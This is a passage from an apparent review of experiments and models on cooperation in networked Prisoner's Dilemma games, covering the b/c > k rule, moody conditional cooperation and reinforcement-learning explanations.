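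A model published the same year had predicted that the network would not affect the level of cooperation. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 players, some mostly cooperating, some mostly defecting and the rest moody, with rates taken from the lattice experiment. The level of cooperation depended only on the shares of the three types, and was the same on a lattice, a random graph, a scale-free graph and in a well-mixed population. The network did affect how earnings were distributed and, slightly, how fast cooperation settled.

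Network reciprocity is absent because nobody in this model copies a successful neighbour, so high earnings don't help a cluster of cooperators spread. Each moody player reacts only to the share of its neighbours who cooperated. If we average that share over all players, each player is weighted by its neighbourhood importance index z. On any network, steady defectors placed at random have an average z of about 1, so they make up about the same share of a typical player's neighbours.

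This argument fails if the steady players occupy special positions. On a star, an outer player sees only the hub. At the rates from the final stage of the lattice experiment, the outer players would cooperate 24 per cent of the time around a hub that always defects and 91 per cent around a hub that always cooperates. The second figure is uncertain because players in the experiment seldom had neighbours who all cooperated. The experiments tested two networks with steady players placed at random, and they don't show how a defector on a hub would affect the other players.

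Having few neighbours may also affect cooperation. An isolated pair of moody players with the final-stage rates would cooperate 67 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for players with many moody neighbours. In a pair, each player's cooperation directly sustains the other's. In the same comparison of experiments, Jung and Hoey report that the number of neighbours stops mattering once it exceeds two.

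### An experiment in which a fixed network helped

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs did not satisfy the degree rule, b/c > k. They arranged people on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. Each player chose one move to play against all their neighbours and saw those neighbours' moves and earnings.

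In the laboratory, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the software reshuffled them every round. Online, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in nine combinations of b/c and the number of neighbours, k. Cooperation stabilised and cooperators formed clusters only in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k. In the other six, cooperation kept declining.

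For payoffs that do not come from a donation game, the ratio corresponding to b/c is (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). In the lattice experiment with 169 students, this ratio was 17/3, or 5.67, which is below the number of neighbours each student had, eight. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used the same payoffs on a lattice with four neighbours, so the condition held, but cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment had only one group on each network, and that secondary school students may have experimented more. Experimenting breaks up clusters because some cooperators defect even when their neighbours have given them no reason to. In Rand and colleagues' own data, 5.1 per cent of cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected when b/c was above k, and 14.1 per cent otherwise.

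Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, ran a new test with 144 people on four-by-four lattices, each with four neighbours, at a ratio of 5. They expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation, but it fell from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

The result counts less against the degree rule than it seems to, because b/c > k is an approximation for populations much larger than k. For N players on a ring or a lattice that wraps around, the same theory requires

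b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With 16 players and four neighbours each, that is 7.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio used | Ratio required | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, lattice | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
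| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Declined |

With this correction, the lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the only exception to the rule in the table. That does not mean people copy neighbours who earn more, as the model behind the rule assumes. There is little evidence that they do. In the experiment of Grujić and Lenaerts, people who could see their neighbours' earnings tended to adopt the moves of more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in earnings was large. But because defectors earned more, showing the earnings slightly lowered cooperation.

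Rand and colleagues suggest another reason why b/c > k might matter. When it holds, a cooperator earns a profit even if only one neighbour cooperates, so people may keep cooperating as long as they do better than they would if everyone defected. On a regular graph, b/c > k is also the condition for a player under the accumulated-payoff rule to always help when it has a single conditional neighbour. Their explanation would account for cooperation surviving beside steady defectors, but it does not fit the other experiments. With payoffs of 10, 7 and 0, one cooperating neighbour was enough for a cooperator to earn a profit, yet cooperation declined.

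Grujić, Röhl and colleagues compared fixed and reshuffled positions and found no significant difference in cooperation or in how the 400 participants chose their moves. A fixed network thus seems to help people cooperate under fairly narrow conditions, when they have few neighbours and the benefit from cooperation is large.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

None of these results explains why people are moody. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, gave each simulated player its own moody rates and let them change under various rules. Usually a single set of rates survived when players imitated one another, and it differed from run to run. Everyone ended up defecting when players instead chose the best response to their neighbours' last moves.

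Only reinforcement learning gave results like those of the experiments. Under this rule, a player becomes more likely to repeat a move that earned more than the player's aspiration level and less likely to repeat one that earned less. With an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, cooperation settled at about 30 per cent on every network, a rate compatible with that of real people.

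Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, object that these players were moody from the start. Their own players don't know what their neighbours do. Each player has only a probability of intending to cooperate, which it adjusts after each payoff. Players sometimes make the opposite move by mistake. The payoffs per neighbour were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table shows one update for a player who had a 50 per cent probability of intending to cooperate, did intend to, and had an aspiration of 0.5.

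| Last move | Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff per neighbour | New chance of intending to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | None | 0 | 40% |
| Cooperated | All | 3 | 88% |
| Defected | None | 1 | 40% |
| Defected | All | 5 | 3% |

A cooperator is satisfied only if some of its neighbours cooperate, so it seems to reciprocate. A defector is satisfied whatever its neighbours do, and cooperative neighbours only confirm its choice. Over many rounds, these players reproduce the moody pattern, even though none of them responds directly to what others do.

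The same kind of learning can reproduce the disagreement between the network experiments. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, learners on a ring cooperated more with fixed than with reshuffled neighbours when b/c was 6 and each had two neighbours. At b/c = 2 the difference was marginal, and it shrank as the number of neighbours grew. This agrees with Rand and colleagues, even though the learners did not compare earnings. But it does not directly explain the decline on the lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues any better than the degree rule does, because players in that experiment had four neighbours and b/c was high.

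Having more neighbours favours cooperation among the learners in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023), who can act on intuition or deliberate. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* describes Q-learners as "soft" conditional cooperators, who tend towards the behaviour that the model's fixed players follow strictly.

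Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the idea on people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and found support for learning. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) instead fits the data from the 1,229 students with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to others. In Jung and Hoey's model, players act on feelings about themselves and their opponents. These simulated players reproduced the indifference to network structure and, in more than two thirds of cases, the moody pattern, but they cooperated too much in the long run. Since quite different models can reproduce the same few regularities, fitting them is a weak test of any one model.

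The learning models differ in how much payoff a player needs to be satisfied, and this matters when its neighbours always defect. In the model of Ezaki and colleagues, the moody pattern requires this aspiration level to be below the payoff for mutual defection. A player surrounded by permanent defectors is then satisfied with defecting, and soon cooperates only by mistake. Cimini and Sánchez favour a higher aspiration level, at which neither move satisfies such a player, so it never settles on defecting.

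Cimini and Sánchez also added permanent defectors to their simulations. Cooperation in the whole population fell from about 30 per cent to 25 per cent when a fifth of the players always defected, and to 20 per cent when two fifths did. The learners still cooperated in roughly a third of rounds, and their moody rates did not change.
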